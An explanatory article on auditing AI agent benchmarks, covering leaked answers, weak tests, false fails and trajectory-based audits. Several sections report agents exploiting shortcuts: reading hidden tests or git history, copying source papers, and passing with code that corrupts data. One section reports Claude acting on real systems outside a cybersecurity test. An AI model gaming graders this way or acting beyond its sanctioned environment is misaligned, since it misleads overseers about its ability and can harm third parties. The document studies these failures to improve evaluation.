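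The second SWE-bench Pro task shows why replaying the recorded exploit is not enough to confirm a repair. An early repair blocked the recorded route through git history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the environment. The copy came to light when one of seven fresh runs read it. The researchers deleted it and ran two models four times each. None of these eight runs reached the protected content, and one passed legitimately. Eight clean runs are weak evidence by themselves, because if agents still found the content one time in seven, all eight would miss it 29% of the time.

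In the remaining task, from Agents' Last Exam, the agent must work out the structure of an industrial robot from files of its parts. Three models had each downloaded an existing description of the robot, from different online repositories. Blocking individual addresses would have left others open, so the repair blocked all outside network access. Each model then made three new attempts. The only pass, by Claude Fable 5, shows that an agent can still do the task without downloading a description.

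Poolside, which develops coding models, met the same difficulty on a larger scale. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how a sudden jump in a SWE-bench Pro score led the company to read the runs. After its engineers cleaned up the local history, agents looked for the project and its fix on GitHub, which hosts the code. The engineers found GitHub harder to block than they had expected.

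Cursor uses a stricter setup. Before the agent starts, Cursor's harness replaces the project's history with a single commit, and it restores the original only for grading. It also blocks network access except to approved package sources. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now also removes later history and network access.

Sealing the environment makes a benchmark less realistic, because it then measures how well an agent works without the project history and web access that real developers use. Cursor gives this as one reason for preferring tasks from private repositories, where the agent can have its usual tools and still not find the answer.

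### How leaks differ between benchmarks

Shortcuts are concentrated in a few benchmarks. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They checked whether the benchmark made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. These steps correspond roughly to exposed, reached and verdict-changing. A language-model judge must cite evidence for each step from the run, the submission or the grading record. A run does not count if the agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use its contents in the submission.

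By this standard 431 runs were positive, 331 of them from a single benchmark, Frontier Science, which poses research questions. Its 494 passing runs came from two models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The score was misleading in about two thirds of them, mostly because the agent had found the paper that the question came from and copied its solution. The two models had similar rates, 65% and 70%, which suggests that the problem lies more in the benchmark than in either model. The true rates may be higher because the judge misses some cases.

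AutoLab had nearly the same rate, 24 of 36 runs. One of its tasks is to design an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts items in order. The best design is publicly documented, and an agent got full marks by writing it down without searching for a design itself. This is a defect if the score is used to claim that the agent can discover such a design, because the result shows only that the agent knows it.

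No other benchmark exceeded 22%, and the judge found nothing in five sets of runs. For five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, Shao and colleagues had picked runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates do not represent all runs on those benchmarks.

In five cases, the researchers could compare scores obtained with and without a shortcut, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Source of the undeserved credit | Difference in score |
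|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the scoring | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback during the task revealed the target | 0.835 |
| MLS-Bench, constructed test | The order of the variables gave away the answer | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The agent copied from the source paper | 0.447 |

These are individual cases, so they cannot serve as an average. The Frontier Science figure is the difference between the average for runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average for the remaining runs (0.403). Other differences between the two groups may account for part of this gap.

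Shao and colleagues also built some shortcuts to test whether their method could recognize them. One involved a speed test that ran each program once to warm up, then timed it on the same inputs. A program could store its answers during the warm-up and look them up during the timed run. Warm-up runs and stored results are both normal, so a reviewer could approve each separately and miss that together they make the measured speed meaningless.

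### Passing code that breaks the instruction

Tests can accept an agent's faulty work even when no answer has leaked. In a task from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the agent had to produce compressed data smaller than a given version. Its code cut off the end of the data. The test compared only the lengths, so the run passed, although nobody could decompress the result.

*TestJack* measures how common such passes are. Its system rejects a passing run only if the code fails a newly written test that the reference solution passes, and only if a second agent confirms that the instruction requires the tested behavior. Anyone can rerun the test, so a rejection is easier to check than a judge's opinion.

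| Benchmark | Passing runs | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

If all the rejections are correct, the success rate across the 8,862 runs falls from 50.6% to 33.2%. DeepSWE accounts for a large part of the rejections. Without it, 18.6% of passes are rejected. DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the highest rates of rejected passes, even though their tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects.

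The researchers also tested how many of these faults an auditor could catch before seeing any runs. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, a language model read the instruction, existing tests and reference solution, then wrote tests for whatever seemed unchecked. These tests caught only 13% of the runs that the full audit had rejected. SWE-ABS, an existing method that also strengthens tests in advance, caught 10%. The system caught 72% when it also audited individual runs, for up to three rounds per task, and applied the resulting tests to all the other runs.

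The comparison measures the methods against the full audit's verdicts, so it doesn't show how many faulty runs any of the methods missed. About half of the runs that each cheaper method rejected were not on the full audit's list. *TestJack* attributes its own method's disagreements with the audit mainly to ambiguous instructions, where a test from one run penalizes another for a defensible choice. But the share of such disagreements was almost the same with and without access to runs, so a greater willingness to reject doesn't easily explain the jump from 13% to 72%. An author who reads an agent's code can see where the agent went wrong instead of guessing.

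The full audit of these three benchmarks cost about $9 per passing run, judging from the reported savings. The version that reuses tests cost 15% as much. By comparison, the static audits by Wang and colleagues cost about $0.60 per task.

### Simulated tests with a live internet connection

In 2026, Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had acted on real systems outside a cybersecurity test. It found them by reviewing 141,006 recorded evaluation runs, a review it began after a similar incident at OpenAI (Willison, 2026, quoting Anthropic). In every case, the prompt had told the model that its environment was a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner.

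By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Its assessment that month, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their environment was real. These runs therefore contain both a defect in the test and an error by the agent.

A reviewer of the task files could easily have missed the defect, because the instruction was clear and the files may not show whether the computer hosting the test blocks outside traffic. The open connection was also evident in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 300 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of them. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it in July. A probe that tried to contact an outside address before each test would have revealed the open connection without an agent.

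### A test for behavior-only defects

A defect is behavior-only if an auditor can't tell from the files or a practical set of probes whether it affects scores. The auditor can test for this with four questions, and a "yes" to any of them is a reason to read runs, even when the files look sound.

| Does the effect depend on... | Example | What auditors can establish without agent runs |
|---|---|---|
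| a live service? | Cybench solutions and BrowseComp answers on public websites | Whether the agent can reach the internet |
| a path that the author did not foresee? | DeepSWE code that shortens the data by damaging it | Whether each requirement in the instruction has a test |
| the agent's ability? | Later commits in SWE-bench | Whether the commits are still in the environment |
| a combination of parts that are each acceptable alone? | A warm-up run and stored results in a speed test | Whether a known combination inflates the score |

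The open connection in Anthropic's tests also resulted from a combination of parts, since the prompt and the network settings could each have been acceptable in a different test. The agent's behavior exposed this defect, but a simple probe would have revealed it too.

If the effect depends on a live service or on the agent's ability, a clean result soon goes out of date, because the service can change at any time and a new model may find what the last one overlooked, as happened with the later commits. By contrast, the answer to all four questions is no for the ScienceAgentBench grader that searches for drug names instead of SMILES strings. A reviewer can prove that defect from two files, and agent runs are useful only to measure how many scores it changed.

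## Runs that failed although the agent did what was asked

A false fail often occurs when an agent gives a valid answer that the task's author didn't anticipate. The author builds the grader around one solution, so it requires details of that solution, such as a function name or the wording of an answer, that the instruction doesn't specify. The grader then rejects the work of an agent that followed the instruction but chose differently. Other false fails come from mistakes in the answer key or in the data the agent has to use.

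Failed runs are a good place to look for these faults because they contain solutions that the author didn't write, often with the grader's reason for rejecting them. Strong agents' failures are the most useful, because the benchmark causes a growing share of failures as agents improve. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject correct work, and each agent is equally good at the sound and the faulty tasks. An agent that can do 40% of the tasks fails 64 of them, including 4 that it did correctly. An agent that can do 90% fails 19, including 9 that it did correctly.

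### Half of the tasks in τ-Bench Airline

τ-Bench Airline has 50 tasks in which an agent works as an airline's customer-service representative. The agent talks with a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues studied runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All the models used the same simple scaffold from Sierra, the company that developed the benchmark.

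The score was pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5), the share of all possible sets of five attempts that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets five successes in a row only 33% of the time, so a fault that spoils one attempt in five greatly lowers the score.

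The search began with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks where stronger agents did worse. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the runs along with the full prompt, the agent's submission and the answer key, and decided whether the grader should have accepted the work. According to the paper's main text, the judges did not see the benchmark's verdict, but the first step of the published rubric requires it. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. The researchers checked every task by hand and confirmed faults in 25.

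Kirgis and colleagues attribute nine of the 25 to conflicts with the policy, eight to ambiguous instructions, and eight to errors in the database or grading. The table divides the last two groups further. Its last column gives what seems to be the simplest way to find each fault, based on the fault's one-line description.

| Fault | Tasks | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key breaks the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids | Compare the key with the policy and the booking |
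| The customer's instructions are unclear | 5 | They don't specify which reservation to cancel | Read the instructions |
| The simulated customer goes off script | 3 | The customer confuses the direction of a flight | Read conversations from real runs |
| The data conflict with each other or with the key | 5 | A date of birth in the key differs from the one that a tool returns | Compare the key with the database |
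| A tool does only part of its job | 1 | The cabin upgrade tool changes only the price | Read the tool's code or probe it |
| The grader mishandles data types | 2 | The grader rejects correct cancellations | Submit the correct actions to the grader |

A careful reader of the files could in principle have found the faults in 20 of the 25 tasks. Two more called for running the grader, although a reader might also have spotted the error in its code. Only the remaining three, in which the simulated customer behaved wrongly, required running a conversation, because a model generates the customer's lines as the conversation proceeds.

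In the nine tasks with policy conflicts, an agent fails if it obeys the policy but can pass if it makes the forbidden change. The scores can therefore favor agents that break the policy, while a company choosing an agent for customer service would want one that follows it.

Removing the 25 tasks raised the mean pass^5 across the models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a mean of about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The evidence that these tasks were faulty comes from the hand checks, not from the increase. The search started from tasks with low success rates, so removing hard but sound tasks would also have raised the average. Measuring how well the agents would do on corrected versions would require repairing the tasks and running the agents again.

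The 40.0% may also be too high. The reduced set probably still contains many of the tasks that Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed, because the rubric covered only false fails. Most of the removed tasks had answer keys that almost no agent matched.

After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues learned that a team at Amazon AGI had already checked the benchmark by hand and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are among the 25. Two unrelated lists of these lengths would share about 12 tasks by chance. The overlap suggests that most of the faults are obvious to anyone who looks closely, although the two teams disagreed about nine tasks.

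### Failed runs on web and desktop tasks

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. They can usually reach the same result in many ways, so a fixed check can easily miss some of them. Dong and colleagues audited 150 failed runs to measure how often this happens. They took 57 desktop runs from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from a public collection of web runs. They had drawn 158 runs but excluded the eight they used to develop their labeling rules.

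Each run received one of four labels: a genuine failure by the agent, correct work that the grader rejected, a broken task, or unclear. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet labeled every run, and two groups of people also labeled 104 of them. For those 104, the final label was the one the two groups chose if they agreed, and otherwise the majority of all four labels. For the other 46, it was the label that both models gave.

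| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failed runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Final state of the computer and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Text of the answer, web address, page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
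| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 runs, 23 (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrongly counted as agent failures. In 16 of them (10.7% of all runs), the agent's work was correct, and only these are false fails in the strict sense. In the other seven, the agent did not have a fair chance to finish.

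The reasons differed by benchmark. In a WebArena task about the top ten posts in a books forum, the agent correctly listed the five that recommended a single book, but the text-matching grader marked the answer wrong. In OSWorld-Verified, the checks on the computer's final state rejected some valid solutions. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine, and then another showed it a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors.

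These rates are rough, especially for single benchmarks. For example, finding no wrong verdicts in 24 WorkArena runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%. The rates also depend on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that all four labelers reviewed, the share of verdicts labeled wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups.

The number of false fails an auditor finds also depends on what the record includes. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. An auditor with text-only records of such runs would probably miss many false fails.

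The 15.3% applies only to failures, so the effect on an agent's score is smaller than 15.3 points. If an agent fails 40% of its tasks and 10.7% of those failures are false, its success rate should be about four points higher.

Of the 150 failures in the audit, 122 were the agents' fault. The most common of these was repeating an action that had no effect, which can look like a sign of a broken interface. In one WorkArena run, for example, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show no results.

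### Scoring errors in HCAST and CORE-Bench

Most faults in the airline and computer-use benchmarks affected one task at a time, but an error in shared scoring rules can affect many. Kirgis and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses to measure agents' abilities, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. In CORE-Bench, the research-reproduction benchmark, overly strict ranges for numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues do not specify whether these figures are relative changes or percentage points.

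The CORE-Bench fault is easy to introduce. Scientific programs that use random numbers give slightly different results each time, so the grader has to accept a range. In an invented example, a benchmark author runs a program a few times, gets values between 0.912 and 0.914, and sets the range accordingly. An agent that runs the same program correctly and gets 0.917 will fail. The fault therefore penalizes agents that really ran the program, and it might favor an agent that copied the published value.

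In January 2026, METR (2026) removed 15 of the 170 tasks it uses to estimate the length of jobs AI agents can complete, updated 53 and added 73. The removals and updates generally addressed confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat on, and scoring errors, so only some of them involved false fails.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from the original benchmark, SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

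OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every reported fault. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | OpenAI's first name for it | OpenAI's later name | Share of the 138 tasks |
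|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | Narrow tests | Overly strict tests | 35.5% |
| Tests demand behavior that the description omits | Wide tests | Underspecified prompts | 18.8% |
| Various others | None | None | 5.1% |

Both named faults cause tests to reject correct work. OpenAI used "wide tests" to mean tests that check for too much. Wang and colleagues' Auto Benchmark Audit uses "too broad" in the opposite sense, for tests that accept wrong solutions.

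OpenAI describes two tasks whose tests require more than the task description asks for. A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a solution without a function of that name fails before the tests check what it does. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes one missing root in an equation solver. The developers' original change fixed three separate problems, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed only the problem in the description and failed the tests.

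Faults like these are common in tests taken from real projects because developers write such tests to check a specific change, not every possible solution.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. Across the whole benchmark, the share is at least 16.4% (82 of 500 tasks). If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record at the time.

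However, some models could pass them, which led to OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not clearly ask for. The model had apparently learned the missing requirement from its training data, because its recorded reasoning mentions that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

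OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks, varying its approach for up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. When a test rejects correct work, a model that relies only on the instruction can lose points unfairly. The faulty tasks therefore partly measure memory, because a model that has seen the solution can still pass.

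OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed these more closely and judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. Most of the faults were again overly strict tests or missing requirements, but the engineers also found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass.

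Agents can pass broken tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 of its 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have guessed the missing details from nearby code, benefited from weak tests, or found the fix in the project's history, as other models did.

### Faults in the files and faults that needed a solution

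The airline table separates faults that a reader could find in the files from faults that needed an agent run to find. The cases from the other benchmarks divide similarly.

| Fault | Can a reader of the files find it? | What else would reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| pylint: tests need an unstated function name | Yes, by comparing the description with the tests | A correct solution with a different name |
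| sympy: tests cover two extra problems | Yes, by comparing the description with the tests | A solution to the stated problem only |
| OSWorld: no battery in the machine | Probably not | A probe of the machine |
| AssistantBench: search engines block the agent | No | A test search from the same machine |
| CORE-Bench: ranges too strict | Only in part, since a range may look reasonable | Repeated runs of the original program |
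| WebArena: grader rejects a correct list | Only in part, since strict matching is visible but its effect is not | A correct answer in different words |
| OSWorld: grader misses valid solutions | Only if the reader thinks of the same solution | A real solution that takes another route |

HCAST is not in the table because Kirgis and colleagues do not describe the bug. An error in scoring code is always there to be read, but a reader might not notice it.

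SWE-bench Verified shows how large this difference can be. The pylint and sympy faults were in the files when three engineers reviewed each task in 2024, and both tasks stayed in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues report that an automated reviewer, Auto Benchmark Audit, rated both as major issues without searching the web or looking up the original code changes, though they do not say whether it had agent runs to read. When it had only the files, it reported a major or minor issue in just 57 of the 500 tasks, so it missed at least 25 of OpenAI's 82.

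Runs can help reviewers find faults even when the files contain all the evidence. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, a filter flagged tasks partly on the basis of failed attempts. Engineers then judged each flagged task from its description, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis or the recorded attempts. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any flagged task, and the files were often enough to confirm the fault. The engineers knew that the filter had flagged these tasks, which may have made them more suspicious. They did not review the other 445 tasks, so the audit does not measure how many faults the filter missed.

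The faults at the bottom of the table are harder to find, because the files show no contradiction until someone solves the task correctly in a different way. Even recorded runs may not expose them. One test in Terminal-Bench 2 assumed that the agent would build the program Caffe with the tool `make`, and rejected valid builds made with another tool, `cmake`. The benchmark's maintainers repaired the test, but Auto Benchmark Audit had missed the fault even with recorded runs to read.

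## The two methods applied to the same tasks

To measure how much recorded runs add to a review of the files, researchers have to audit the same tasks twice, once with the files alone and once with the files and the runs. Wang and colleagues did this with Auto Benchmark Audit, and Tu and colleagues with BenchGuard.

### Eight benchmarks audited in both modes

Wang and colleagues ran both modes of their system on eight benchmarks. With runs added, the share of tasks flagged with a major issue was 8.5 percentage points higher on average and the share with only minor issues was 2.4 points lower, a net increase of 6.1 points. Part of the increase in major issues may come from tasks that moved from minor to major, since a run can show that a gap in the instruction stopped an agent that should have been able to fill it.

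On SWE-bench Verified, the static mode reported major issues in 21 tasks and the trajectory mode in at least 33. The second figure is a minimum worked out from the researchers' recomputed leaderboards. One agent had passed 374 of the 500 tasks, or 74.8%, and its score rose to 80.0% after the researchers removed every task in which the trajectory mode had reported a major issue. A rise that large requires removing at least 33 tasks, even if the agent had failed all of them. Most of the trajectory mode's findings on this benchmark are probably real, because reviewers checked 25 of its major findings by hand and fully confirmed 23.

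Each mode also tended to find some kinds of issue that the other missed.

| Evidence | Issues that this mode tended to find alone |
|---|---|
| Files and runs | Contamination while the agent works; changes in the environment since release; failures that produce no error message |
| Files only | Ambiguous metadata; leaks from the test suite |

The trajectory auditor had more evidence than the static auditor but still missed some defects that the static auditor found. One possible reason is that long run records draw the auditor's attention away from the files. Another is that the two auditors' instructions also differ. The static prompt directs the auditor to the benchmark's whole repository and to notes from the agent that collected the files. The trajectory prompt's guide to its inputs lists the tests, the reference solution and the environment files, but not the whole repository or the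 notes. Comparing the two modes therefore does not measure what an auditor could find from runs alone.

### What 53% agreement means

On average, the static mode also reported 53% of the major issues that the trajectory mode found, ranging from 29% to 63% across benchmarks. These figures exclude AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, because its sample was too small.

The measure gives the share of the trajectory mode's major tasks that the static mode also flags, not the reverse. Suppose the trajectory mode flags 30 tasks as major, the static mode flags 21, and both flag 16. The static mode has then found 53% of the trajectory mode's tasks (16 of 30), while the trajectory mode has found 76% of the static mode's (16 of 21). Wang and colleagues report only the first kind of percentage, so their result cannot show how much an auditor would miss by skipping the static review.

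The 53% figure can also be too high or too low as a measure of whether the two modes found the same faults. The comparison appears to use each task's highest severity, so two different faults in the same task would count as agreement. A fault that both modes found would count as disagreement if the static mode rated it minor.

A larger problem is that a second audit of the same evidence could produce different findings, because the auditor runs with the default sampling settings. Wang and colleagues report no comparison between repeated runs of the same mode. If a second trajectory audit repeated 95% of the first one's major findings, then most of the disagreement between modes would come from the evidence and the prompts. If it repeated only 60%, most of the disagreement could come from the auditor's variation between runs.

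Buchanan and colleagues provide a rough idea of how much auditors can differ when they have the same evidence. They had two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, assign each of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks to a main defect category or to "no defect". Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three cheaper models only decided whether to flag each task, and their pairwise kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.77. In two of the three pairs, the models disagreed on 20 of the 89 tasks. These results compare different models rather than repeated runs of one model, and kappa can't be compared directly with the 53%, but they show that two audits can disagree even when they use the same evidence.

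### Does the auditor just flag failed tasks?

When Wang and colleagues removed every task that the trajectory mode had flagged, whether as major or minor, from five benchmarks, agents' scores rose by an average of about 10.5 points. But the trajectory mode has access to the test results, and removing tasks that agents had failed would raise scores even if those tasks had no defects. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the flagged tasks were defective.

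The prompt gives the auditor some protection against mistaking an agent's failure for a benchmark defect, because it excludes the agent's own errors and says that passing runs can also reveal defects. To check the results, the researchers sorted tasks by whether the agent had passed and whether the auditor had reported a major issue. If the additional flags in trajectory mode merely followed failure, they should have been concentrated in failed tasks. On most of the benchmarks, however, the share of tasks that were both passed and flagged was at least as large in trajectory mode as in static mode.

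This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, but the verdict may still influence the auditor. A link between flags and failures wouldn't prove bias either, because a grader that rejects correct work causes failures. A better test would be to audit the same runs with the pass or fail result hidden and count how many findings change. People would need to check the findings that disappeared, because the grader's output is often the best evidence of a false fail, and hiding it would remove some correct findings.

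### BenchGuard with full programs and with short summaries

Tu and colleagues also compared BenchGuard audits with and without evidence from agents. On ScienceAgentBench, the evidence was the program that the agent had written, its result and the grading log. On BIXBench, it was a short, agent-generated summary of the agent's work. The auditing model's prompt for using an agent's program includes instructions not to assume that the agent is correct and to treat the program as one plausible reading of the task.

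The table shows how many known defects each model matched exactly.

| Auditing model | ScienceAgentBench, files only (of 12) | With agents' programs | BIXBench, files only (of 24) | With short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
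| All five pooled | 11 | 12 | 20 | 21 |

On ScienceAgentBench, four models improved and none got worse. Recall rose from 83.3% to 91.7% for Opus 4.6, a gain of one defect, and from 58.3% to 83.3% for GPT-5.4, a gain of three. The models also reported more findings on the defective tasks, 194 compared with 145, which gave them more chances to match the list. But the share of findings that at least partly matched a known defect rose for every model, so they were not simply guessing more. The cost of running all five models rose by about a fifth, from $22.72 to $27.57.

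Even with the programs, only one of the five models, Opus 4.6, found the defect in task 78, where test data had contaminated the reference solution.

On BIXBench, Gemini 3.0 Flash gained five exact matches and Opus 4.6 lost five, while the total across the five models barely changed, from 53 to 54. When partial matches are included, Opus 4.6's count fell only from 19 to 18, so it usually still identified the right part of the task but described the faults less precisely.

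With the summaries, the pooled models exactly matched just one defect that they did not exactly match without them. A question asked for a "KEGG enrichment" analysis, a way of testing which biological pathways a set of genes belongs to, without saying which of two common methods to use. The summary showed the analysis an agent had chosen, which made the ambiguity easier to see. All five models missed another ambiguous term, "frequency ratio", both with and without the summaries.

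Tu and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how much the records contain. This makes sense, since a full program shows every column, filter and threshold that the agent chose, while a short summary may leave out the choice that the instruction failed to specify. However, the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the two benchmarks also differ in their graders and in how their lists of known defects were compiled. The researchers report only one result per model and setting, so some of the gains and losses could be chance. Giving the models full programs on BIXBench would test the explanation directly.

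### The Terminal-Bench 2 repairs

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed repairs to 22 tasks without using Auto Benchmark Audit's findings, so Wang and colleagues could test the system against an independent list. They excluded four tasks whose repairs they considered routine maintenance and divided the other 18 into 21 issues. The trajectory mode matched 14 of these exactly (66.7%), matched three partly and missed four.

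The table lists the four misses, with the pass rates that Buchanan and colleagues measured across agents before and after the repairs.

| Task | Issue that the audit missed | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| fix-git | Leftover installation files made cheating possible | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| query-optimize | The grader required an unchanged database file, but the instruction did not say so | 50.0% | 43.3% |
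| train-fasttext | The grader's software could not load some valid models | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | The test rejected valid builds made with `cmake` | 5.0% | 69.2% |

The pass rate changed little or fell slightly in the first three tasks, so these misses may have had little effect on average scores. The small drop on fix-git suggests that few passes depended on the leftover files, although chance could also explain a drop of that size. The files could still be harmful, because another agent might use them more often. The large rise on the Caffe task had several possible causes, since the maintainers also changed its instruction, time limit and memory.

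The audit did better on the defects with the largest effects. It matched every listed issue in four of the five tasks whose pass rates rose most after the repairs, and one of two issues in the fifth, the Caffe task. This is expected of an auditor that reads runs, because a fault that makes nearly every attempt fail leaves evidence in nearly every record.

Inspecting runs is less helpful when the evidence can be explained without a benchmark defect. A changed database file looks like carelessness by the agent, and a model that won't load looks like it was saved badly. Leftover files may not appear in the record unless an agent opens them. The query-optimize fault could also be found in the files by comparing the instruction with the test.

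The recall of 66.7% (14 of 21) depends on which issues are counted. The researchers set aside four tasks, including one with too little memory, a limit that can make correct work fail. The audit's findings matched none of the repairs to these four tasks. Counting each task as one missed defect would lower recall to 14 of 25, or 56%. The 21 issues also include one that the maintainers had not fixed, a grader that downloads data while it runs. The audit found this issue, so removing it would lower recall to 13 of 20, or 65%.

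The audit also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers' proposal did not cover. Reviewers checked the 11 findings in the seven tasks with major issues and judged eight correct, one partly correct and two wrong. One confirmed issue is that an image-classification task has no instructions for preparing the images.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 21 issues the static mode would have matched, so the result shows how well an auditor can do with both files and runs, but not how much the runs contributed.

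Buchanan and colleagues tested their own auditing system against the final set of 28 repaired tasks. The system read both files and recorded runs, with web search turned off so that the models could not look up users' reports of defects. It flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 repaired ones, for a recall of 71.4% and a precision of 57.1%. This is a weaker test than Wang and colleagues' because the system's findings had helped the maintainers decide what to repair.

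The system was also unreliable at identifying tasks broken by outside changes. Agreement between the cheaper models on this category was low (kappa of 0.21 to 0.41), so the researchers relied on reruns of the reference solution instead.

### Code review with and without the author's trajectory

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence from code review, though it looks for faults in agents' code rather than in a benchmark. Three coding agents each attempted all 113 tasks in DeepSWE, producing 339 solutions. Another agent then reviewed each solution, sometimes with access to the trajectory of the agent that wrote it.

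To get a list of known problems, the researchers had a language model compare each solution with the task's reference solution and write review comments, 882 in total. In an earlier test on 100 code changes that people had reviewed, this procedure recovered 81% of the human reviewers' comments on average. Recall in the main experiment is the share of the 882 comments that the reviewing agent also made, averaged over six combinations of coding agent and review software.

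| What the reviewer used in addition to the code | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% |
| The full trajectory | 25.87% |
| The full trajectory, but only after a first look at the code | 27.08% |
| Evidence that the reviewer selected from the trajectory before reading the code | 27.83% |
| The user's and agent's messages, without tool calls or results | 29.03% |
| A list of questions, each linked to evidence in the trajectory | 30.35% |

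Providing the full trajectory helped in four of the six combinations. In the other two, the reviewer lost only one or two matches out of 185 comments, which could easily be chance. The gain may have been small because reviewers opened only about 10% of the trajectory text. Organizing or shortening the record worked better, and not just because reviewers made more comments. For code by GPT-5.5 reviewed in OpenAI's Codex software, for example, reviewers made 394 comments with the question list and 376 with the code alone.

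In one case, a trajectory led a reviewer to a fault. An agent was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts data into typed objects, and wrote in its messages that the feature would preserve developers' custom conversion rules. The reviewer wrote a test for this claim and found that the new code ignored such a rule. The message only suggested what to test, and the test result was the evidence of the fault.

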